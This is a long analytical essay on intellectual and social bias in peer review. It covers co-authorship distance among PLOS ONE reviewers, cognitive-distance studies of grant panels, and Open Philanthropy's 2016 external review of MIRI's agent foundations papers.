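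### Whether reviewers ignored novelty and importance

Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers close to a manuscript's authors judged it more favourably, even at a journal where taste and self-interest should have mattered less. They inferred by elimination that these reviewers probably belonged to the same school of thought as the authors and shared their views on contested questions of method.

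Low agreement between reviewers gives this some support. Inter-rater reliability was just 0.19, even though the journal asked reviewers to judge only validity. Teplitskiy and colleagues call this comparable to reliability at conventional journals, but measured by intraclass correlation, it is well below the average of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found.

However, many reviewers didn't judge only validity. For *Reading Peer Review*, Eve, Neylon and colleagues (2021) read 78 randomly chosen *PLOS ONE* reports, and 60 of them commented on the work's potential, novelty or significance. The journal invited such comments to help editors decide which papers to highlight after publication, but most of these reviewers treated novelty as a merit or its absence as a fault. One wrote that a paper was not close to publication, "mainly due to lack of novelty".

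A reviewer can complain about novelty and still score only validity, though Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may not have followed the instructions. Taste is much harder to rule out than the journal's policy suggests. This matters because shared taste, like shared beliefs about validity, should fade gradually with distance between reviewer and author. Someone with access to the reports could check whether closeness raises scores just as much among reviewers who never mention novelty.

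### Leftover nepotism

The argument from low competition depends on reviewers doing favours only when a prize is scarce. A favour at *PLOS ONE* was worth less to a friend than one at *Nature*, but it also did less harm, since no stranger lost a place. A publication there was still useful to a former student looking for a job. *Concern over tacit conflicts of interest in PLoS ONE peer reviews* (Times Higher Education, 2014) reports a complaint from Jamie Timmons, a professor of systems biology, who had sent the journal several examples of papers by colleagues or collaborators of the editor who oversaw their acceptance. His complaint was an allegation about editors, not reviewers, but it suggests that unlimited space does not remove the worry about favouritism towards friends.

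Teplitskiy and colleagues also argue that if nepotism were important, hiding the authors' names should have reduced it, yet in trials at other journals this made little or no consistent difference to reviews. But they mention a 1998 trial in which reviewers who could not identify the authors did not appear to favour close colleagues. This result fits poorly with their explanation, because a reviewer who likes a paper for its methods should like it just as much without the names.

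Their best evidence is that reviewers at distance 2 scored the same manuscript 0.088 points higher (misprinted in the text as 0.88) than reviewers at distance 3 or more. They assume that neither group had much to gain from helping the authors, so nepotism should have affected both about equally.

That assumption is doubtful for some reviewers at distance 2. Two neuroscientists who trained in the same lab and each published with its head, but never with each other, are at distance 2. They may be old friends, and both may benefit if the lab is well regarded.

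The gap of 0.088 is also uncertain. Teplitskiy and colleagues give no standard error for it, but their other figures imply one of roughly 0.04, so the true gap could be from about 0.01 to 0.17. They stress that the gap between distances 1 and 2 (0.144) is statistically indistinguishable from the gap between distances 2 and 3+. This uncertainty makes it hard to tell a sharp drop after direct co-authors from a gradual decline.

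Some of their other results look more like a sharp drop. In simple comparisons of first-round scores for the same manuscript, without the regression, direct co-authors scored 0.42 points higher than reviewers at 3+, while reviewers at distance 2 scored only 0.09 higher. In later rounds, direct co-authors still scored 0.30 points higher than reviewers at distance 2, but in the other comparisons the more distant reviewer was very slightly kinder. (Later rounds are weaker evidence, because reviewers had usually seen each other's reports by then.)

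The closest replication also found that reviewers' favour did not decline gradually with co-authorship distance. Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2023), in *Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing*, studied nearly 8,000 submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*. They compared different reviewers' verdicts on the same paper, and each reviewer's verdicts on different papers to account for reviewers who are lenient with everybody. Direct co-authors were almost 10 percentage points more likely than very distant reviewers to recommend something better than rejection, although this difference was only marginally significant. Co-authors of co-authors were no more favourable than very distant reviewers.

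| Comparison with the most distant reviewers | Direct co-authors | Co-authors of co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience, regression (Teplitskiy and colleagues) | +0.23 points | +0.09 points |
| Neuroscience, simple comparison (Teplitskiy and colleagues) | +0.42 points | +0.09 points |
| Economics, chance of avoiding a "reject" (Carrell and colleagues) | +9.6 percentage points | −2.0 percentage points |

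This doesn't refute the neuroscience result. The economics journal accepts only about 6% of submissions, which leaves more scope for nepotism. Teplitskiy and colleagues had also warned that their findings might not apply to economics, where researchers share more of their methods. Carrell and colleagues found that reviewers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to be positive about authors from their own PhD programme. Shared training could explain that, but so could loyalty. Still, the argument for schools of thought depends most on the claim that favour extends beyond direct ties, and the only evidence for that claim is a modest gap in one field.

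### Familiarity, reputation and the authors' own suggestions

A reviewer who is close to the authors may simply understand the manuscript better. Suppose a lab analyses its recordings with a technique that only a few neighbouring labs share. A reviewer from one of those labs recommends minor revision, while a distant reviewer can't follow the analysis and asks for major changes. The distant reviewer doesn't belong to a rival school and might have approved of the technique if someone had spent an afternoon explaining it.

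Teplitskiy and colleagues reply that a finished manuscript, unlike a grant proposal, should contain everything a reviewer needs. But in about a fifth of the reports that Eve and colleagues read, reviewers admitted to gaps in their own knowledge or understanding. Knowing a lab well can also lower a score if the reviewer knows the lab is careless. Familiarity would raise scores on average mainly if reviewers mark down what they can't follow, which seems plausible.

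Reputation is another possibility, because *PLOS ONE* used single-blind review, in which reviewers see the authors' names but stay anonymous. PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers* list this as the default today. An author's general fame can't explain the result, since both reviewers of a manuscript see the same names. But a lab may be well regarded by researchers close to it and unknown to others. Close reviewers would then judge its papers more leniently because of who wrote them, and this effect could also fade gradually. Hiding the authors' names would remove this effect but not any preference for the school's methods.

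The reviewers' own prominence is a weaker alternative explanation for the pattern. Prominent reviewers tend to be closer to the authors, so they might have produced the pattern by being kind to everyone. But Teplitskiy and colleagues adjusted for prominence, and reviewers with more co-authors were, if anything, slightly harsher.

The authors' suggestions of reviewers are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Authors had suggested more than half of the direct co-authors who reviewed their manuscripts, and a smaller share of reviewers at greater distances. Teplitskiy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network captures real affinity. But authors presumably suggest the people they expect to be most lenient, so the co-authors who ended up as reviewers may have been more lenient than the average co-author. Acuna and colleagues found that author-suggested reviewers scored the same manuscript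 0.22 points higher than editor-chosen reviewers. The regressions on distance don't adjust for who suggested the reviewer, so some of the bonus for closeness may come from authors picking sympathetic reviewers.

Authors may pick reviewers because they belong to the same school of thought. They also seem to know whom to avoid. In the 42 cases where a manuscript had both a reviewer the authors had asked the journal to exclude and one chosen by the editor, the unwanted reviewer scored it 0.80 points lower on average, a much larger gap than any that distance produced. This could reflect rival schools, personal quarrels, or authors who knew which experts would spot their mistakes.

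### Schools that nobody measured

Teplitskiy and colleagues inferred from co-authorship whether a reviewer and an author belonged to the same school of thought. This method counts two modellers on different continents as very distant if they have no co-author in common, and an experimentalist and a modeller as close if they once wrote a paper together. Errors like these would tend to hide the effect of schools, so the true effect could be larger than 0.11 points per step. But friendship, familiarity and local reputation also follow the co-authorship network, so the true effect of schools could also be much smaller.

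A more direct test would use only reviewers at 3+, who are unlikely to have personal ties to the authors. A researcher would classify reviewers and manuscripts as experimental or computational, then check whether modellers score computational manuscripts higher than experimentalists do. If they do, and the gap is smaller or reversed for experimental manuscripts, nepotism would be a poor explanation.

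Teplitskiy and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive" in places but conclude that schools of thought appear to explain "some, if not most" of the variance in reviews that earlier researchers attributed to taste and nepotism. "Some" is plausible, but "most" is too strong, because distance and the controls together explain less than 1% of the variation in scores between reviewers of the same manuscript. Reviewers from different schools may disagree in ways that co-authorship doesn't capture, but the study gives no evidence of how much.

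We also can't tell from the study whether close reviewers were too lenient or distant reviewers too harsh. The economics data provide weak evidence against leniency. Among papers that the journal accepted, those with two or more connections between author and reviewer received about 48 more citations, which we wouldn't expect if close reviewers had let weak papers through. But the difference is only marginally significant, and connected researchers may cite each other more. Close reviewers aren't always more lenient, since reviewers in a medical school's grant competition were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise.

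### Why excluding close colleagues would not remove the effect

Journals usually deal with favouritism by asking reviewers with close ties to the authors to step aside. PLOS's *Competing interests for reviewers* covers reviewers who have published with the authors in the past five years, shared a grant with them or recently worked at the same institution. Rules for editors are similar, and *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (2023) reports that recent collaboration and shared affiliation are among the ties they mention most often. PLOS also asks about rivals, but a reviewer who thinks the methods of a whole school of thought are unsound may not regard its members as personal rivals.

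Even a strict rule that replaced every co-author with a reviewer at distance 3+ would remove less than half of the total bonus in neuroscience. In every 100 reviews, about 8 come from direct co-authors, who each add 0.23 points compared with reviewers at 3+, or 1.8 points in total. Another 24 come from reviewers at distance 2, who each add about 0.09 points, or 2.1 points in total. A five-year rule would remove even less, because it would still allow co-authors from more than five years ago.

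The journal could also exclude reviewers at distance 2, but it would lose about a third of its reviewers, probably including many of those who know the subject best. If the distant reviewers are the ones who are mistaken, the remaining scores would also be less accurate. Excluding close colleagues would be a better remedy if the whole effect were nepotism among direct co-authors, as the economics results suggest it might be in that field.

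Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the network, so that they expose each other's assumptions and the editor can see where they disagree. An editor who looks only for expertise may still choose reviewers from the same part, because large schools supply most of the experts. Suppose 80 of the 100 qualified reviewers for a topic are experimentalists and 20 are modellers, and the editor picks two at random. A modeller's manuscript will go to two experimentalists about 64% of the time, while an experimentalist's manuscript will go to two modellers only about 4% of the time. The modeller is therefore much more likely to face two sceptics, even if none of the 100 has met the authors or has a conflict of interest to declare.

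## Grant reviews in which intellectual distance was measured

Co-authorship is a crude guide to whether researchers think alike, so some studies of grant review have instead used what reviewers and applicants write about or cite. In an experiment at an American medical school, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. In several Swedish grant competitions, however, intellectual closeness to the reviewers was mostly associated with success.

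### One minus a cosine

Intellectual distance measures how little a reviewer's past work overlaps with the work under review. Wang and Sandström, who call it cognitive distance, count how often each person has cited each earlier paper. This gives every applicant and reviewer a list of numbers, or vector. The similarity of two people is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the distance is what remains when the cosine is subtracted from one:

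$$\text{distance}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

In their example, author A has written two papers and author B three, and between them they cite six references.

| Times cited | Ref. 1 | Ref. 2 | Ref. 3 | Ref. 4 | Ref. 5 | Ref. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Author B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top of the fraction is 2×3 + 2×3 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 14. The bottom is √10 × √22, or about 14.83. The cosine is therefore 0.94 and the distance 0.06, so the two are very close. A distance of 1 would mean they had no references in common, and 0 that they cited the same references in the same proportions. Publishing more doesn't in itself change the distance, which would still be 0.06 if B published ten times as much with the same citing habits.

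A and B wrote one of these papers together, and its references count for both of them. Without the joint paper, the vectors would be (1,1,1,0,0,0) and (2,2,1,0,1,1), and the distance would rise to 0.13. Wang and Sandström consider counting joint papers a strength of the method, because people who collaborate tend to think alike. But it makes cognitive particularism harder to separate from institutional particularism, since a single joint paper can more than halve the distance between a reviewer and a friend.

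The vectors can also hold keywords or topics, and the choice makes a big difference to who counts as close. Rahman, Guns and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the match between evaluators and evaluees*, used the journals in which people publish, and counted publishing in related journals as partial similarity. They examined how well expert panels at the University of Antwerp covered the research groups they assessed, but not whether closer panelists were kinder.

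### The medical school experiment

Boudreau and colleagues persuaded a medical school to let them redesign the first stage of a real competition for research on endocrine (hormonal) disease. Individual researchers submitted 150 short proposals, each describing an idea or hypothesis. The 12 with the highest average scores won $2,500 each, and the winning ideas shaped a second competition for $1 million in seed grants.

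The evaluators were 142 members of the school's faculty. About a third had published on endocrine disease, another third had not but had co-authored with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the subject. Each evaluator scored a random block of 15 proposals, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 14 scores per proposal. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's names, and the evaluators neither knew nor spoke to one another. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its "impact on disease care, patients, or research".

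A trained librarian gave each proposal keywords, about 12 on average, from Medical Subject Headings, the list of 26,579 terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index medical papers. To measure distance, Boudreau and colleagues calculated the cosine between these keywords and those on each evaluator's own papers, then ranked all the pairs of evaluator and proposal from closest to most distant. Because they used ranks, the most distant pairs are distant only by the standards of one medical school. Even the evaluators in those pairs were successful medical researchers, with far more in common with the applicants than an economist has with an English scholar.

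The random assignment removes a problem in the *PLOS ONE* study, where editors had apparently sent better manuscripts to closer reviewers. The 15 scores from each evaluator also allowed a second kind of comparison. Suppose a thyroid specialist gives a thyroid proposal 5 and a diabetes proposal 6, while a diabetes specialist gives them 8 and 7. The thyroid specialist is harsher in general, by two points on average, and the proposals are equally good on average. But each specialist has scored the proposal from his or her own field one point lower than the other. The main regression isolates that last pattern:

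$$\text{score}_{ij} = \beta \cdot \text{distance}_{ij} + \delta_i + \eta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here δ<sub>i</sub> absorbs how generous evaluator *i* is to everybody, and η<sub>j</sub> absorbs the quality of proposal *j*.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Standard error | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators outside the disease area, against those inside it | +0.37 | 0.10 | Proposal |
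| Most distant pair, against the closest | +1.10 | 0.19 | Proposal, and whether the evaluator is outside the area |
| Most distant pair, against the closest | +0.86 | 0.33 | Proposal and evaluator |

Closer evaluators therefore gave lower scores, with a difference of about one point out of ten between the closest and the most distant. The last estimate is the most trustworthy because it is the only one that adjusts for how strict each evaluator is. The first could arise if endocrinologists were a strict group, and the second if the evaluators whose work was close to many of the proposals happened to be strict. The last estimate is also the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

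The full range makes the effect look larger than it would usually be in practice. Two evaluators picked at random are on average only a third of the range apart, a difference of about 0.3 points. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.6, so most of the disagreement had nothing to do with distance. The effect would matter more if a funder gave one proposal three specialists and a rival proposal three outsiders. If those groups were half the range apart, the specialists' proposal would score 0.43 points lower, which in a close competition could easily be enough to lose it the grant.

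Nearly all the evaluators seem to have scored intellectually close proposals more harshly. When Boudreau and colleagues let the effect of distance vary by evaluator, it averaged 1.48 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. If the individual effects follow a normal distribution, fewer than one evaluator in a hundred was kinder to close proposals. The standard deviation is uncertain, but even if it were twice as large, the share would be only about one in nine.

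In regressions limited to applicants from inside the university, who submitted about half of the proposals, the effect of distance was 1.48 points (standard error 0.59), no smaller than in the whole sample. If specialists recognised their colleagues' projects without names on them, as they might well have, friendship should have made close evaluators more generous to those proposals and so reduced the effect.

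### Did proposals drop 30 places?

Boudreau and colleagues ranked 150 proposals twice, once by the average score from all their evaluators and once by the score from the intellectually closest evaluator. A typical proposal's two positions were 31.8 places apart, in either direction. Times Higher Education reported that a proposal in an evaluator's own specialism fell by about 30 places on average, but this can't be true in general, because when one proposal falls in a ranking another has to rise.

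They call this difference "staggering", but most of it probably has little to do with expertise. One person's score is much noisier than an average of 14. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and from that figure one can estimate what would happen if a randomly chosen evaluator replaced the whole group. Assuming normally distributed scores, the typical proposal would move by about 32 places even if distance had no effect at all. (Two completely unrelated rankings would differ by about 50.)

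Boudreau and colleagues tried to deal with the noise by adjusting the closest evaluators' scores for personal generosity and distance. The two rankings then moved further apart, but only among the better proposals. They take this as a sign that, among good proposals, experts notice fine differences that other people miss. It could also mean that experts share tastes that outsiders don't, and we can't tell which from the rankings alone.

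### Experts who see more flaws

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists are harder on work like their own because they see more in a proposal, and most of the extra things they see are faults. Any medical researcher can see the promise of a new treatment for diabetes, but it takes a specialist to know that the proposed mouse strain develops a different form of the disease, or that the key measurement is unreliable. Outsiders and specialists would then give similar credit for the idea, but only the specialists would take points off for these faults.

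This fits what Lamont's panelists said about experts being tough on their own fields. Sandström notes in *Plasticity and Bias in Peer Assessment* that many applicants complain that their reviewers are too remote from their field to understand the research question. If the medical school's evaluators are any guide, reviewers closer to the field would have given these applicants lower scores.

Boudreau and colleagues reached the explanation mainly by ruling out two alternatives. The experiment did not test it directly, since that would have required evaluators to list the faults they found.

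The average score changed with the evaluator's distance, and there was no sign that scores became more scattered. This fairly clearly rules out the explanation that distance only makes judgements noisier, since noise would scatter the scores without changing their average.

The other possible explanation is self-interest. An evaluator might mark down close proposals because the applicants compete with her for money and attention. Boudreau and colleagues reasonably reply that a competitor should mind only the very closest work, whereas scores rose steadily across the whole range of distance. They also expected a self-interested evaluator to be hardest on work that was both close and new, and found no significant sign of this. That is much weaker evidence, because the estimate of −0.38 had a standard error of 1.06, so the effect could be large in either direction. But the evaluators had published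 about ten times as many papers as the applicants, so most of them probably had little to fear from a junior colleague's seed grant.

If the explanation is right, the lower scores are more accurate, and a funder who wants good judgements should seek out close reviewers and then make sure all applicants are treated alike. Boudreau and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for each evaluator's general severity and distance from the proposal. For example, if an evaluator at the 10th percentile of distance gives one proposal 6 and an evaluator at the 90th gives another 6.7, the expected effect of distance (0.8 × 0.86) explains the whole gap, and the funder should treat the proposals as about equal. The adjustment makes scores from different evaluators comparable, but it can't reveal flaws that a distant evaluator missed.

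### A separate penalty for novelty

A proposal can be close to an evaluator's work and still be new to everyone. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had not appeared together in any earlier paper in PubMed, a database of some 21 million biomedical articles.

The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), after adjustment for the evaluator, the applicant's record, the topic and features such as the number of figures. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts misunderstand very new ideas because they interpret them with knowledge that no longer applies. They concede that very novel projects may also be worse on average.

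This finding is much less reliable than the one about distance. Evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals, but novelty can't be randomly assigned, so the estimate depends on how well the adjustments account for other differences between proposals. Before any adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score is only −0.03. The adjusted analysis covers just 689 evaluator-proposal pairs, all from applicants inside the university. At about 14 evaluators each, that is roughly 50 proposals, and the adjustments include a separate term for each keyword. With so many terms and so few proposals, the estimates can be unstable. The same regression also implies that each additional paper an applicant had published lowered the score by 0.15 points, although the evaluators couldn't see who the applicant was. I would not be surprised if another set of proposals gave a very different penalty.

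### Keywords do not identify schools

The main result, that evaluators were harder on work that resembled their own, does not rule out cognitive particularism, because the experiment measured resemblance by topic. Medical Subject Headings record the disease, the organism and often the technique that a paper deals with, but not which side the author takes in an argument.

Suppose two fisheries scientists have both published for years on cod, catch records and population models. One believes that old catch records can support a forecast, and the other has spent a career trying to show that they can't. Because their keywords are the same, the formula puts both at the same small distance from the proposal to forecast cod stocks. The believer gives it 9 and the sceptic gives it 3. A marine biologist who works on seals, and has no opinion about catch records, gives it 7. The close evaluators average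 6, one point below the distant one, as in the medical school result. Yet both close evaluators may have scored the proposal according to their school of thought.

If the specialists had split into camps, their scores should have been more spread out than the outsiders' scores. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the spread was 21% smaller for the most distant pairs than for the closest, but with a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero or around half. This counts against the idea that every proposal divides the specialists as sharply as the cod proposal does. Milder divisions, or bitter disputes over a few of the 150 proposals, are still possible.

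Reference lists should measure intellectual distance somewhat better than keywords do. Wang and Sandström argue that a researcher's citations reflect their research tradition, while the words in their titles and abstracts reflect only the subject. Even so, the sceptic in the example has to cite the believers to criticise them. Wang and Sandström also suggest that two researchers who are close but have never collaborated are probably competitors, so a short distance can indicate either an ally or a rival.

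### Awards to groups close to the reviewers

Ulf Sandström began measuring intellectual distance in Swedish competitions several years before Boudreau and colleagues published their experiment. Wang and Sandström summarise two of his earlier projects. The first, from 2009, used shared references to map the groups that applied for Linnaeus Grants, large awards that the Swedish Research Council introduced in 2005. Losing groups had fewer connections to the reviewers than winning groups did, even though the losing groups' papers were better cited. The second, from 2010, covered three large calls for "excellence" grants and found that all the winning groups were more similar to the reviewers than the losing groups were.

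Travis and Collins would have predicted this pattern. The citation scores count against the simplest innocent explanation, that the winners were just better. However, citations are a weak measure of quality, and these are comparisons of past decisions, with no random assignment. A funder that has already decided which lines of research it wants may recruit reviewers from those lines. The winners would then resemble the reviewers because the funder favoured both, even if the reviewers were impartial. In *Plasticity and Bias in Peer Assessment*, Sandström himself raises the possibility that the selection of reviewers helps some applicants and hurts others.

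Personal ties are another possible cause. Reviewers in these competitions presumably knew who the applicants were, and collaborators share references. Sandström reports that having a friend on a Swedish medical research committee gave applicants a bonus of about 15%. This is institutional particularism, and a measure based on references would partly capture it.

Studies of academic hiring have found something similar. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 abstracts, which found that committees were more likely to select candidates whose research closely matched a member's own, regardless of the quality of the candidates' publications. But a department may have good reason to hire someone its members can work with, whereas a grant reviewer may never meet the applicant.

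### Nine awards in infection biology

Wang and Sandström then looked more closely at one competition. In 2013 the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research offered 225 million kronor for research on how microbes and parasites cause disease, and received 57 proposals. Fourteen referees living in Sweden, some of them from industry, chose 28 for a second round. Nine foreign referees reviewed those, and the foundation funded nine proposals. The referees could see the applicants' names and CVs.

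Wang and Sandström measured distance with the formula for shared references and, separately, with a computer model that sorted the words in titles and abstracts into 40 topics and estimated how much each person wrote about each topic. They compared each main applicant with every referee and kept only the shortest distance, so an applicant counted as close if at least one referee did similar work.

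In the first round, intellectual distance made no obvious difference. Some referees had published nothing, so their distance from applicants was hard to calculate. Applicants did better if they had published in highly cited journals or written some very highly cited papers.

In the second round, six of the nine winners were relatively close to a referee by topic, two were very distant by references, and one was in between. Wang and Sandström conclude that referees tend to support both familiar and unfamiliar work, and that applicants in between do worst. They suggest that referees may be less strict about research they don't know well, which is similar to what Boudreau and colleagues found.

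However, "close" and "distant" come from different measures. By references, nearly all applicants were distant, mostly between 0.95 and 1, so a winner who was close by topic could easily have been distant by references too. To show that applicants at a middle distance did badly, Wang and Sandström would need to place all 28 finalists on one scale and compare success rates along it.

Nine awards would be too few to settle the matter anyway. Six of the winners were close, but how surprising that is depends on how many of the 28 finalists were close. If 14 were, and the foundation had picked the winners at random, six or more of the nine would have been close about 21% of the time. If only 10 were, the figure would be about 3%. Whether the result looks like chance therefore depends on where the line between "close" and "in between" is drawn, and Wang and Sandström did not fix that line in advance.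 The claim about distant applicants rests on two people, and it might not have been made if the foundation had chosen two other finalists instead.

Wang and Sandström also had no access to the proposals, so they had to assume that these were of similar quality. They would have placed an applicant who was moving into a new line of research according to her old one.

They nevertheless recommend that funders avoid reviewers who are very close to the applicants or very far from them. They take this idea from research on companies, which learn most from partners that are neither too similar nor too different. But learning from a partner is a different task from judging one, and a moderately distant reviewer may miss the same flaws that the medical school's outsiders seem to have missed. In their conclusion they are more cautious, and call for further tests before anyone bases a policy on the result.

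## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Wang and Sandström had no access to the Swedish proposals, and funders seldom publish what their reviewers write. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy published reviews of a programme of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Most of the reviewers were unimpressed by the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2016). In 2017 it gave far more, partly because of one enthusiastic review.

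### Agent foundations

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and at first mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it turned to technical research, most of it in a programme called agent foundations. The programme aimed to work out mathematically how a very capable AI system should reason and make decisions, before anyone knew how to build one.

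Part of the programme dealt with logical uncertainty. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) explains the problem using the 10<sup>100</sup>-th digit of π. That digit is fixed, so on the traditional view the probability that it is 7 is 0 or 1. But nobody knows the digit, so a sensible reasoner would put the probability at about 1 in 10. MIRI wanted general rules for assigning such probabilities.

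Another part dealt with reflection, or how a system can reason about systems like itself. Suppose a program must prove that a new version of itself reasons soundly before installing it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent, sufficiently powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't prove that a new version using the same logic is sound.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, explains that MIRI used logic because mathematicians already have good tools for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". MIRI did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of theorem provers. Soares thought it would be very hard to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. Open Philanthropy and its advisers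 expected more from safety research closely tied to machine learning. The two sides therefore belonged to different schools of thought within alignment research.

### The papers and their reviewers

Open Philanthropy reviewed five papers or results that MIRI considered noteworthy. It had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to see what an extra hire might contribute, and wanted to avoid papers written with Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, so the five were not simply MIRI's best work. Soares had also suggested a game theory paper that he thought more likely to impress outsiders, but it was not among the five.

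Open Philanthropy says the external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, but its counts for the individual papers add up to only seven reviews. The internal reviewers were four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unwritten and confidential, so MIRI presented it to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

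Soares reproduces an email in which Open Philanthropy explained what it wanted from the external reviewers and the advisers. The external reviewers would judge the argumentation, the novelty of the results, how hard they were to get, and their significance for understanding "reasoning under deductive limitations". Only the advisers would judge whether the results reduced AI risk. They would also judge how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda itself.

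In the published reviews, external reviewers answered in words, without numerical scores, and estimated how long someone else would need to derive similar results. Before the reviews came in, Soares forecast whether the external verdict on each paper would be "good", "bad" or "meh".

| Paper | External reviews | Soares's forecast of "good" | What the external reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 1 | 10% | An important milestone; about 20 people in the world could start such a project at once |
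| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 20% | Not particularly interesting; "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 2 | 8% | Faulty proofs, and an expert could replicate the results in a couple of weeks; adds very little, and a graduate student could derive it in a day or two |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | 25% | Unpublished; Open Philanthropy calls the paper's reviews "very mixed" |
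| Logical induction | 0 | None | No external review |

Both reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* disliked it, but they disagreed about previous research on unbounded delays. One pointed to two earlier lines of work that allowed for such delays, while the other knew of no earlier work on them.

### The decision to give $500,000

Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. After talking to its advisers, it compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

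Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the research. Instead, it gave $500,000 for one year, equal to about a quarter of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making a grant anyway. It called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative" because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, so in effect it gave its reviewers' verdict less weight. Other funders were unlikely to pay for such research, so the loss could be large if the reviewers were wrong. MIRI's unusual pessimism about AI also added some intellectual diversity to the field, and MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem when almost nobody else was writing about it. A minor reason was that MIRI's staff deserved something for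 the time they had spent on the review.

### The case that the results were modest

The simplest reading of the reviews is that competent outsiders found little of substance in the papers. The best evidence is how much MIRI conceded. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of the review that estimated the work would take a graduate student a day or two. He also wrote that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* offered a particularly interesting algorithm in its own right.

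The complaint about faulty proofs is also hard to attribute to a school of thought, since whether a proof has a gap does not depend on one's views about AI. Soares had said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called that result incorrect. He later accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications that it said filled the gaps.

The reviewers also did not dismiss everything MIRI wrote. One praised the HOL paper. Soares had given it only a 10% chance of a good verdict, so he overestimated the resistance in at least that case. But the HOL paper also fitted an existing academic field better than the others did. It had appeared at an established conference on theorem proving, and one of its authors was a major contributor to the software it used. Reviewers who applied the standards of their own fields would probably have liked it best too.

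The more critical review of *Inductive Coherence* is better evidence of fairness. The reviewer found the underlying problem "very interesting" but objected that MIRI's definition didn't help solve it. The definition guarantees that a probability eventually settles on some value, but a reasoner who must act soon has no apparent way to tell how close the current estimate is to that value. A researcher who fully shared MIRI's aims could have made the same objection.

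Owen Cotton-Barratt, a MIRI donor that year who knew mathematics PhD students at Oxford, thought the comparison with a graduate student was "bemusingly unfair". He argued in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016) that much of MIRI's achievement was finding a technical way to state the problems, and that solving them might then be easy. Steinhardt replied in the comments that reviewers had considered this, and quoted their questions about whether the definitions were the right ones. Cotton-Barratt then accepted that the review had been "at least significantly concerned with theory-building". He still gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, but he thought Open Philanthropy suspected that if nobody could clearly explain the value of some work, it might have little.

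### The case that the reviewers used the wrong standards

On the other reading, the reviewers judged the papers as contributions to their own fields, although MIRI had written them for a different purpose. For example, the critical reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* pointed out that its algorithm takes double-exponential time, which makes it hopeless in practice. Soares agreed about the running time but compared the algorithm with existing theories of ideal reasoning, which can't be computed at all. He replied that in that context "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", which is progress.

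The question about difficulty may have been unsuitable too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, wrote before the reviews that the techniques that end up in safe AI would probably have very simple cores. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If he was right, a graduate student's ability to derive a result in two days is no objection to the result. But trivial results look easy as well, so a funder can't use this defence to identify which easy results are valuable.

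Cognitive contextualization would not have helped much, because agent foundations was not an established discipline with standards that a professor could look up. Open Philanthropy also asked the external reviewers to disregard the work's effect on AI risk, so they could hardly have given the papers credit for it, although it was MIRI's main reason for doing the work.

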